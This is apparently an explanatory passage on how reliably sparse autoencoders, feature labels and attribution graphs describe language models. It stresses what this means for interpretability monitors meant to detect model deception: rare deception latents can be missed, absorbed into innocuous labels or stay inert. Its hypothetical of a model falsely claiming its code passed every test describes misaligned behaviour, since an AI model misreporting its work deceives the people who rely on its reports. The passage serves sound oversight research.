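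where p(t) is the original model's probability for token t and q(t) is the probability with the SAE inserted. Say the original model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first word comes next, the loss is the same in both cases, but the KL divergence is 0.42. The SAE has moved 0.3 of the probability from the second word to the third, so it would change the model's choice of word about 30% of the time.

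### Why 97.5% can mislead

The score of 97.5% compares the SAE with a baseline so poor that almost any reconstruction would look good. Zeroing the layer raises the loss to 10, which is about what a model would get by guessing at random among 22,000 tokens. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 6.0, the same SAE with the same errors would have scored 95%.

The choice of baseline also matters in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives both versions of the score for SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model. The smallest SAE recovers 91.5% of the loss when the baseline is a zeroed layer, but only 87.6% when the baseline is the average activation, which harms the model less.

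The more serious problem is that the loss is an average. An increase of 0.2 could mean every prediction is slightly worse, with the right token getting about 82% of its former probability. It could also mean 95% of predictions are unchanged and the loss on the other 5% has risen by 4, which leaves the right token with less than 2% of its former probability. If those are the tokens where the model does arithmetic or recalls a fact, it has lost an ability while still writing fluent text. Loss recovered is 97.5% in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to test the model on tasks with the SAE inserted, as some of the work that Engels and colleagues cite has done.

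### Results published in 2026

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several types of SAE on three language models. A ReLU SAE uses a sparsity penalty like the one described earlier, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps a chosen number of latents active on average. Some of their results with 500 million tokens of training data were:

| Model | SAE type | Size of dictionary | L0 | Loss recovered (zeroed baseline) |
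|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 65,536 | 81 | 99.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 65,536 | 162 | 99.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 65,536 | 107 | 97.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 65,536 | 1,924 | 99.7% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 16,384 | 163 | 91.0% |

The SAE with the highest score is also the hardest to use, because it needs 1,924 latents for a typical token. An activation in Gemma-2-2B is only 2,304 numbers long, so the SAE's description is barely shorter than the activation. The BatchTopK results are much more impressive, since about 80 latents are enough to reach 99%. However, these models are small, and each score is for an SAE at a single layer.

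Reconstruction quality varies by layer. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at every layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. SAEs for the MLP outputs, and for the activations passed on after each layer, preserved the model's performance well in the first two layers, much less well in the next three, and gradually better after that. SAEs for attention outputs generally did worse. Allowing more latents to be active hardly changed explained variance but usually improved the model's predictions, so a good score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

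### The limit of detection

Every laboratory assay has a limit of detection, the smallest amount of a substance it can reliably distinguish from none. A negative result doesn't rule out a smaller amount. For an SAE, the limit depends largely on how often a concept occurs in the training text.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so training favors common concepts and can leave the dictionary without a latent for a rare one, such as deception. Suppose a latent for some concept would remove 50 units of squared error each time the concept appeared. If the concept appears at one token in 1,000, the latent reduces the error by 0.05 units per token on average. If it appears at one token in a million, the average reduction is only 0.00005 units.

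Loss recovered would not reveal the omission. If the SAE drops something the model uses at one token in 100,000, and the loss at those tokens rises by 5, the average loss rises by 0.00005. In the earlier example, that lowers loss recovered by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training specialised SAEs for rare concepts, which makes sense if a developer already knows which concepts to look for.

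Leask and colleagues found a clear example of an omission when they compared two GPT-2 SAEs. The larger SAE, with 1,536 latents, has a latent for the common and harmless phrase "make sure", but the smaller one, with 768, has nothing similar. When the larger SAE's latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 at other times. The larger SAE's error also rose, but only from 2.23 to 2.52.

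Some of a dictionary's latents may also be dead, meaning they are never active. Dead latents reduce the dictionary's effective size, so some training methods add a loss term that pushes inactive latents to reconstruct what the others miss. Researchers can't always tell a dead latent from a rare one. A latent that is active once in 10 million tokens on average has about a 37% chance of never being active in a sample of 10 million. It would look dead in that sample, even though it might be relevant to safety.

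### The structure in what is left over

If an SAE's errors were random noise, little would be lost, and a better method could not remove them. Engels and colleagues tested whether the errors are random by trying to predict them. Using about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the error from the original activation, then tested it on held-out activations. Across SAEs, the formula predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. A similar formula predicted the size of the error even better, typically 70% to 95% of its variance. The errors therefore contain a good deal of information, which researchers call "dark matter".

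Part of an explanation might be that SAEs tend to understate activations, which would make the error a faint copy of the activation. Engels and colleagues checked this. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, where a faint copy would have had about 1. (Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way: 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.)

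The part of the error that the linear formula can't predict is more troubling, because in the middle layers of the two Gemma models it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided L0 was fixed. A stronger method of choosing latent values reduced the total error slightly but left this part almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues also trained one new SAE on the unpredictable part and another on the predictable part. The first fitted worse, and its latents were harder to interpret. They suggest that the unpredictable part may not be made of undiscovered linear features at all, in which case a bigger dictionary would never capture it. That is still a hypothesis, and in some other layers this part did shrink a little as dictionaries grew.

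Larger SAEs also mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. So if a developer finds no sign of deception with one SAE and again with a larger one, the two results together are not strong evidence that deception is absent, because both SAEs could have missed the same signs.

### Text unlike the training text

An SAE learns directions that help reconstruct activations from its training text, and it has to use those same directions on any other text. Suppose each activation has three numbers, and the third is nearly always zero in training. An SAE with the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) will reconstruct the training activations almost perfectly. If a new kind of text produces the activation (3, 0, 4), the SAE's best reconstruction is (3, 0, 0). The latent value of 3 is correct, but the reconstruction misses 16 of the activation's 25 units of squared length.

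Researchers usually test SAEs on text like the training text, so published scores rarely show how well the SAEs work on other kinds of text. He and colleagues trained their SAEs on educational web pages and evaluated them on other pages from the same collection. The models were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had trained them further to follow users' requests. A safety team would want to use SAEs on such a model while it was talking to users or writing code, and scores on educational pages don't establish how well the SAEs would work there.

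Ghosh and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much a mismatch between training and use reduces fidelity. They trained some SAEs on a random sample of activations and others on a sample chosen to be as varied as possible, which contained too many unusually large activations. With 5 million tokens, a BatchTopK SAE recovered 97.9% of the loss after random sampling and 95.1% after varied sampling. The comparison is imperfect because the first SAE had 80 latents active on average and the second only 51. But their ReLU results suggest that the number of active latents doesn't fully explain the gap. One SAE from the varied sample recovered 93.4% with 133 active latents, while one from the random sample recovered 95.6% with only 83. The mismatch seems to reduce loss recovered by a few percentage points even when all the text comes from the same source. The drop could be much greater for text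 in a different language or format, so a developer should measure fidelity on the kind of text the tool will be used on.

### Training again from a different seed

A trained SAE gives the same values for the same activation every time, so in that narrow sense its precision is perfect. The variation comes from training, which starts from random numbers determined by a "seed". A different seed can lead to a different dictionary.

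Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many latents two SAEs share when only their random seeds differ. They trained both SAEs, with 32,768 latents each, on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The latents in an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs every latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

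Only 42% of the latents were shared, even though the similarity threshold of 0.7 allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. In an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. The SAE trained with one seed had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted quite well when it would be active. The nearest latent in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. A researcher with only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect that such a latent could exist.

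Overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries or let more latents be active, and it rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs were more repeatable than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of latents active at each token. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. The 42% figure therefore depends on how the SAEs were designed and trained. But the changes that lowered repeatability, such as larger dictionaries, are ones that researchers make to improve reconstruction.

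### Changing the amount of data

Ghosh and colleagues found that the amount of training data an SAE needs is very different for reconstruction and for repeatability. They compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, across two dictionary sizes and two sparsity settings, those trained on 5 million tokens recovered 97.9% to 98.7% of the loss, compared with 98.7% to 99.2% for the reference SAEs. The extra 495 million tokens therefore improved loss recovery only slightly.

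Yet only 2.2% of the latents from 5 million tokens matched the reference, compared with 28.9% at 50 million. ReLU SAEs again did better, with their match rate rising from 28.4% to 47.3%.

Many more latents pass a looser standard, which only requires a latent's encoder and decoder to match the same partner, however weak the resemblance. At 5 million tokens, 66.6% of BatchTopK latents pass. But such partners can be almost unrelated. In one ReLU example, a latent for medical words, particularly about cancer, had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code snippets.

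Some of the mismatch probably has causes other than the data, because Paulo and Belrose found plenty of it between SAEs trained on identical data. Ghosh and colleagues' figures may also overstate how many latents would match if the two SAEs started from different random weights. In two of the three matched pairs they print, the latents have the same position number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights.

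They also prove that more data will make two dictionaries converge only if training finds the best possible dictionary and there is just one best dictionary. If several fit the activations equally well, no amount of data will determine which one training finds.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers also have to choose how many latents the dictionary will have. If SAEs found a model's basic features, a larger dictionary would add the features a smaller one had missed and leave the rest unchanged. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Some latents, such as the one for "make sure", reduced the error because they added information the smaller SAE lacked. Others increased it because they duplicated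 information the smaller SAE already had, so they had to replace some of its latents rather than be added to them.

Some of these replacements resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once. For example, suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with just one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combinations even though they contain no new information. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a simple system of two latents. When two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, the usual sparsity rules favour one that mixes a general feature into a more specific latent over one that keeps the two separate.

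Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents, to see whether those directions had parts. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and a few others, including words that start with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is far from complete, but it does show that many latents can be divided into parts.

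The size of the dictionary therefore affects which latents a developer can monitor. One SAE might have a single broad latent for deception, while a larger one might have separate latents for false excuses, scams and bluffing in games. A developer with a rule that raises an alarm when the single deception latent is active would need to rewrite it for the larger SAE.

### Whether different dictionaries are equally usable

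Paulo and Belrose propose treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. On this view, two SAEs can decompose the same activations into different features and both be useful.

The best evidence for this reply comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and dictionaries half the size, and they required only similar decoder directions for a match. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs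 or almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their being active less often.

They also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs occupied much the same region of activation space, which fits the comparison with maps. But the region's effective dimension is around 60% of that of the whole space, so some overlap would be expected anyway.

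The reply works when a researcher uses a dictionary to get ideas and then tests them by other means. It also works for a detector built on one SAE that the developer never retrains. If a latent in that SAE reliably identifies known lies, it doesn't matter that training with another seed would have produced different latents, just as a blood test isn't invalid because another manufacturer's version uses different antibodies.

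One latent in one SAE is not enough to support a claim about the model itself. If a researcher says on that evidence that a model "has a feature" for flattery, the latent may have appeared only because of the random seed used to train the SAE. Claims that a model lacks a feature are even weaker, since another seed or a larger dictionary might have produced the missing latent. Validation also doesn't transfer from one SAE to another. If a company validates a deception latent and then trains a new SAE, it may find no close counterpart, and even a good one would need testing again.

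One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries this way and, after some further training, got explained variance close to that of an ordinary SAE. The approach is sensible for studying what a model does most of the time, but riskier for safety. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so keeping only the recurring latents tends to discard the rare ones. In a model that seldom deceives anyone, those may include the latents that represent deception.

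## Whether the learned features are real and correctly labelled

Even a latent that recurs in every SAE trained on a model may not correspond to anything the model represents, and if it does, its label may describe something else. A laboratory with similar doubts about a blood test would run it on samples containing a known amount of the substance and on blanks containing none. Researchers do the equivalent of the first by planting known features in artificial activations and counting how many an SAE finds. As blanks, they use SAEs and models that have learned little or nothing, and apply the usual tests to them.

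### Planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in artificial activations, each 100 numbers long. Each feature was a random direction, and each activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. The researchers trained four types of SAE on these activations (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), giving each one 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, which matched the planted data. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and keeps the latent at zero below it. Matryoshka has to reconstruct activations from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the whole, which encourages it to put general features first.

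When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, meaning that each of these had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. The BatchTopK SAE had an explained variance of about 0.67, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its latents. The JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly.

In a real model some features are far more common than others, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with feature frequencies from about 1 activation in 16 to about 1 in 300,000. All four SAEs now had an explained variance of about 0.71. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

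An SAE can miss over 90% of the features and still reconstruct activations fairly well, partly because some features appear much more often than others. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances. An SAE that found exactly those features would miss every feature that appears in fewer than about 1 in 35 activations.

Frequency can't explain the failures when all features were equally common. Those failures probably occurred because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space so densely that the SAE can approximate activations using the wrong ones. Among 3,200 random directions, the best match for a given activation would typically have a cosine similarity of about a third with it. That direction alone would account for about 11% of the activation's squared length, and the SAE can combine 20 directions.

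*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can only be present if "dog" is. The paper recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents, so at least three-quarters of the features can't have a latent of their own. This is deliberate, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that real models also have more features than an SAE has latents.

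One evaluation matched each latent to the planted feature it most resembled and measured how well it indicated that feature's presence. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of a latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that it detects. The best SAEs, which were Matryoshka SAEs, scored about 0.88 out of 1. Linear probes trained with labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The SAEs' score also excludes every feature that no latent resembles.

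Reconstruction was again a poor guide to the quality of the latents. A matching pursuit SAE selects its latents one at a time, each chosen to account for what the earlier ones missed. It had the highest explained variance of all the SAEs, but its latents were poor. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance went up and its latents got worse.

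Nobody knows how closely either experiment resembles a language model. Both assume, as SAEs do, that features are fixed directions that add together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore regard their benchmark as an easy case and argue that an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because they had to guess how many features a model has and how crowded they are, and a real model's features could be less crowded. They estimate that their benchmark is about as crowded as Gemma-2-2B would be with a billion features. Korznikov and colleagues' features occur independently of one another, which is unrealistic, though the TopK SAE's 99.9% shows that their simpler task was possible.

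The experiments also rank SAEs differently. Matryoshka SAEs came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, but last when Korznikov and colleagues tested their own four types on the same benchmark with different settings and a different score. TopK SAEs had an advantage on planted features but not on a real model. These experiments establish that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while recovering features very poorly, but a developer can't use them to work out what fraction of a real model's features an SAE has found.

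### How researchers score a label

For a real model there is no list of true features to compare with, so researchers often rely on whether the latents have good labels. A dictionary may have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to read, so language models usually write the labels and grade them. Korznikov and colleagues' procedure is typical:

1. They choose 200 latents at random, leaving out dead ones.
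2. For each latent, they collect up to 15 passages on which its value is highest, and GPT-4o-mini writes a short description of what the passages have in common.
3. They assemble 100 test passages. The latent is active on 50 of them, at varying strengths, and inactive on the other 50, which they pick at random.
4. A separate GPT-4o-mini model reads the description and predicts, for each passage, whether the latent is active.
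5. The label's score is the fraction of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

A variant called fuzzing tests labels on individual tokens. The researchers mark some tokens in each passage, and a language model uses the label to judge whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

Both methods test whether a label predicts when a latent is active. A latent with a score of 0.9 clearly responds to something a reader can describe, but the score doesn't establish that the model learned it, because the SAE might have produced an equally describable latent from almost any starting point.

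### SAEs with random parts

To find out, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while preventing part of each SAE from learning. If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has discovered the model's features, these handicapped versions should do much worse. There were three:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions are random and never change. The SAE can only learn when to use each one.
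- **Frozen encoder:** the pattern that each latent responds to is random and never changes. The SAE can learn how strong the match must be and which direction to add in response.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They compared these with ordinary SAEs on label scores, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing finds the single latent that best separates examples with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that latent classifies new examples. Causal editing changes latent values to alter one fact without altering others. For example, an edit might make the model output that Paris is in Japan but still output that Parisians speak French.

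The summary of their results is striking. The baselines scored 0.87 on labels against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single baseline got all three scores. The detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs, with about 160 latents active, are less uniform:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
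| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, and the headline editing figure comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The headline label score almost certainly comes from the soft-frozen decoder too, since the detailed results list 0.88 for that decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had label scores above 0.7.

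The most surprising results come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is a much weaker control than a random SAE. Its decoder directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which lets each one turn by up to about 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 represents a lot of learning. The encoder, which determines when the latent is active, is unrestricted.

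Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any latent's starting direction. This rules out a latent that points exactly at the feature, but not one that points largely towards it. Their further experiment addresses that possibility better. They raised the required similarity between each latent and its starting direction to 0.95, which limits the latent's similarity to a feature perpendicular to that direction to about 0.31. Causal editing still scored 0.68 and probing 0.64.

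The causal editing score averages two parts, one for making the intended change and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing fails the first part completely and passes the second completely, so it should score about 0.5. Results from another model, Llama-3-8B, support this. One frozen SAE had an explained variance of zero and did no better than guessing on probing, but scored 0.485 on editing. Fully trained SAEs on the same model scored only 0.53, so the test hardly distinguished a working SAE from a broken one. On Gemma, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is also close to what an ineffective edit would get.

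The trained SAEs usually did better than the baselines. Across 30 comparisons on two models, their advantage was statistically significant in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing, so it is too strong to say that the baselines "match" them. Still, the best latents of an SAE with a frozen decoder classified concepts almost as well as a trained SAE's, even though the frozen decoder's directions contain no information about individual concepts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is because, among more than 70,000 latents, some will line up with any concept by chance. A probing score of 0.72 is therefore little evidence that an SAE has isolated a concept, unless the researchers also report a frozen SAE's score.

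Small gaps on such tests may not mean much. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, which includes sparse probing. He concluded that researchers should stop using two of its metrics at their usual settings. He also concluded that the other metrics vary more when rerun on the same SAE, and are worse at separating good SAEs from bad ones, than researchers had assumed.

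### Models that have learned nothing

A stricter blank randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every parameter with random numbers of similar size. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model, and randomised the rest. They also used each model as it was before training. An SAE trained on any of these models can't find features that the layers learned, because the layers haven't learned any.

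They scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores from the random versions overlapped with those from the trained one. The gap was clearer for the smallest models. In a separate control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random numbers, so the same word had a different embedding every time, and scores fell to about chance.

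That control suggests that a latent can have an accurate label while reflecting only the text, not anything the model has learned to compute. A random network still turns the same word into similar numbers whenever it appears, so an SAE can find a latent that responds to the word "bridge". "The word bridge" accurately describes that latent, so a high score for that label is correct.

Heap and colleagues could distinguish latents in trained models from those in randomised models with another measure, the entropy of the tokens that activate a latent. Entropy is low if a latent responds to one token and high if its activity is spread over many. It rose in the later layers of trained models, where one would expect more abstract features, but was generally lower in randomised models and didn't rise in the same way. The control with scrambled tokens also had high entropy, so high entropy isn't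 enough by itself, but combined with a good label it is evidence that a latent is more than a word detector.

This weakens the result when it is applied to a latent labelled "deception". A random network is unlikely to have produced the latent if it is active on misleading sales pitches, forged letters and evasive answers that have no telltale word in common, but could have produced it if it is mostly active on the word "lie".

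Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They cite an earlier study of one-layer models in which label scores clearly separated trained models from random ones, and another in which SAEs found much more structure in models trained on chess than in random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomised GPT-2 and also got high label scores, but the latents didn't recur across seeds, whereas many of the trained model's latents do. Checking whether latents recur can therefore reveal differences that label scores don't. An answer in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, relays the view of Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers that the results are valid but partly due to the labelling method. This account is second-hand but consistent with the entropy measurements, because latents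 for single words are the easiest to label.

### A wrong label with a high score

A latent that reflects something the model learned can also be mislabelled. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* paper gives an example from a model doing addition. The researchers first read one latent as "the sum ends in 5", but it stood for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Such a sum always ends in 5, so every example that activated the latent fitted the wrong label.

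Automated scoring would probably not have caught this. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 10 give a sum ending in 5. Suppose the latent is active on only two of these, 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, and a grader with the label "the sum ends in 5" is tested on 50 sums that activate the latent and 50 random sums that don't. The grader would be right about all the active sums and wrong about roughly four of the inactive ones, because 8 of the other 98 pairs, such as 2 + 3 and 7 + 8, also give a sum ending in 5. The wrong label would score about 96%, or nearly 100% if the inactive passages were ordinary text instead of sums.

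The score is so high because the inactive examples are too easy. If the researchers had used only sums ending in 5 as inactive examples, the same label would have scored 50%, no better than guessing. Those near misses distinguish the two explanations, but someone has to think of the alternative before choosing them.

A label such as "deception" can be too broad and still score well. If a latent responds only to financial fraud, every passage that activates it is about deception, and few random passages are, so the label would get an excellent score. A developer might then take the latent for a general detector of deception. To find the error, someone would have to test the latent on deception that has nothing to do with money, such as forged letters and false alibis.

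### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a latent's label describes most of its activity correctly, but the latent fails to activate on some cases the label covers. David Chanin and colleagues, who named the problem, studied it using the first letters of words, where the right answer is easy to check. A latent might activate on most words beginning with S but not on "short", because a more specific latent for "short" activates instead.

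Training favours this for the same reason that it favours a single latent for a blue square over separate latents for blue and square. An SAE could represent "short" with the general latent for S and a second latent for whatever else is particular to the word, but a single latent that covers both is sparser. The general latent is still useful for other words, so it remains in the SAE but does not activate on "short".

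This problem can arise whenever a general feature is present in every case of a more specific one, which is common in language. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports that Chanin and colleagues found it in SAEs trained on real language models, and that changing the dictionary size or sparsity did not resolve it.

A developer who monitors a general deception latent could miss cases in the same way. If the model produced one type of deception often enough in the training text, such as false claims that its code had passed every test, the SAE might have a specific latent for it. The general latent could then stay at zero in those cases. The information would still be in the dictionary, but under another label, perhaps an innocuous one like "software test results".

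Label scoring is badly suited to finding passages that contain the feature but don't activate the latent. Half its passages are chosen because the latent is active, so these missed cases can only appear in the other half. If they make up 1 in 10,000 inactive passages, a random sample of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of including one. To find them, a researcher needs to collect passages that contain the feature and then check whether the latent is active. This is easy for first letters, which can be identified from spelling, but much harder for deception.

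### Latents that point the right way but stay inactive

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Mohamed Abdessalem Bal measured how often a latent with the right direction never activates. He used a small artificial model that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions. He matched each feature to the latent with the most similar direction, presented the feature alone 500 times, and checked whether the latent ever activated. He calls a latent that never did "causally inert" because removing it can't change anything.

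Bal compared two TopK SAEs, one allowing 4 active latents, which roughly suited the artificial data, and one allowing 13. In an earlier comparison, SAEs with 13 active latents had about a thirtieth of the reconstruction error of those with 4, but found a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 for only 11% of features, compared with 100% for those with 4.

In the audit, 2 of the 22 matched latents in the better SAE were inert, as were 17 of 22 (77%) in the worse one. Few of the worse SAE's matches passed the 0.9 threshold, so the abstract can't be right to describe the 77% as a share of features that did, and the figure is not a good estimate of how often well-matched latents fail. When Bal retrained both SAEs with stricter controls on the computation, 18 of the worse SAE's matches passed the threshold, and 3 of those were inert. In the better SAE, 2 of 22 were again inert.

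Every inert latent in the retrained SAEs had the same cause. The small model represents some pairs of features in opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and an SAE can learn one latent, with the direction (1, 0), for both. Researchers who ignore the sign when they compare directions will count this latent as a perfect match for each feature. But latent values can't be negative, so the latent is active for the first feature and always zero for the second. Comparing directions with their signs would have revealed the problem.

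These latents still worked for steering. When Bal added the latent's direction in reverse, the missing feature's output rose, with little effect on the others. A developer who tested the latent only by steering would correctly conclude that it controls the feature well, but might then use it as a monitor, where it would never raise an alarm.

Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts and 16 short prompts for each. Only 7 concepts had a latent whose cosine similarity to the concept's direction reached 0.5, and 1 of those 7 latents was inert. With so few cases, the true rate of inert latents among such matches could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. One latent was the closest match for 8 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. It might respond to something they share, or there might be too few prompts to give an accurate direction for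 each concept. A single author did the audit, mostly on an artificial model and a single training run, so it shows that the failure can happen but not that it is common.

The check takes very little work, because it only requires running the encoder on examples that contain the feature and counting how often the latent is active. It would detect an inert latent, as well as one that fails to activate on some of the examples because of absorption, as long as someone chose the examples without looking at the latent first.

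## Whether an attribution graph describes the model or only its replacement

An attribution graph combines many latents into an account of how a model reached one answer. Researchers compute the graph from a replacement model, in which a transcoder replaces the original model's MLPs. The graph may therefore contain steps that occur only in the replacement, even if every latent is real and correctly labelled.

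*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced this form of the method and tested it on two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### The replacement model

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of latents at every layer. Those at layer ℓ read the model's activation there, xℓ, and take the values

aℓ = JumpReLU(Eℓ xℓ)

where Eℓ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU applies each latent's threshold. The CLT predicts the output of the MLP at layer ℓ from the latents at that layer and all earlier ones:

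ŷℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ aℓ

Each matrix D contains the directions that the latents at one layer add to the MLP output at another. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷℓ and the real MLP output, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with 88 active on a typical token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7%. Haiku was harder to imitate, since its CLT had a higher error despite having more latents and more of them active at once.

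When the CLT replaces every MLP at once, an error at one layer changes the input to the next, so errors can build up. Ameisen and colleagues found that the 18-layer model and its replacement had the same most likely next token on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They kept only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, for the other half of these prompts, a graph of the replacement would explain an answer that the model didn't give.

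### Correcting the replacement for one prompt

To avoid this, researchers build a "local" replacement model for each prompt they want to study:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and its normalisation denominators, which are the numbers it divides activations by to keep them at a standard scale.
2. They compute the CLT's latents from the recorded activations and subtract its predictions from the true MLP outputs. The differences are the errors.
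3. They run the CLT in place of the MLPs, hold the attention patterns and denominators at their recorded values, and add the errors back as constants.

The local replacement model now has exactly the same activations and output as the original, but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, only on the prompt used to compute the errors. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the CLT predicts 8. The correction is +2, and it stays at +2 when a researcher changes an earlier latent, even if the CLT's real error would then be −1 or +5.

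Exact agreement between the replacement model and the original on the prompt is not evidence that the graph is right. Even an untrained cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would agree exactly, because the error terms would make up the difference. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the harder requirement that the replacement reach the output by the same internal steps as the original. They test it by perturbing both models and comparing the responses.

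### Edge weights and influence

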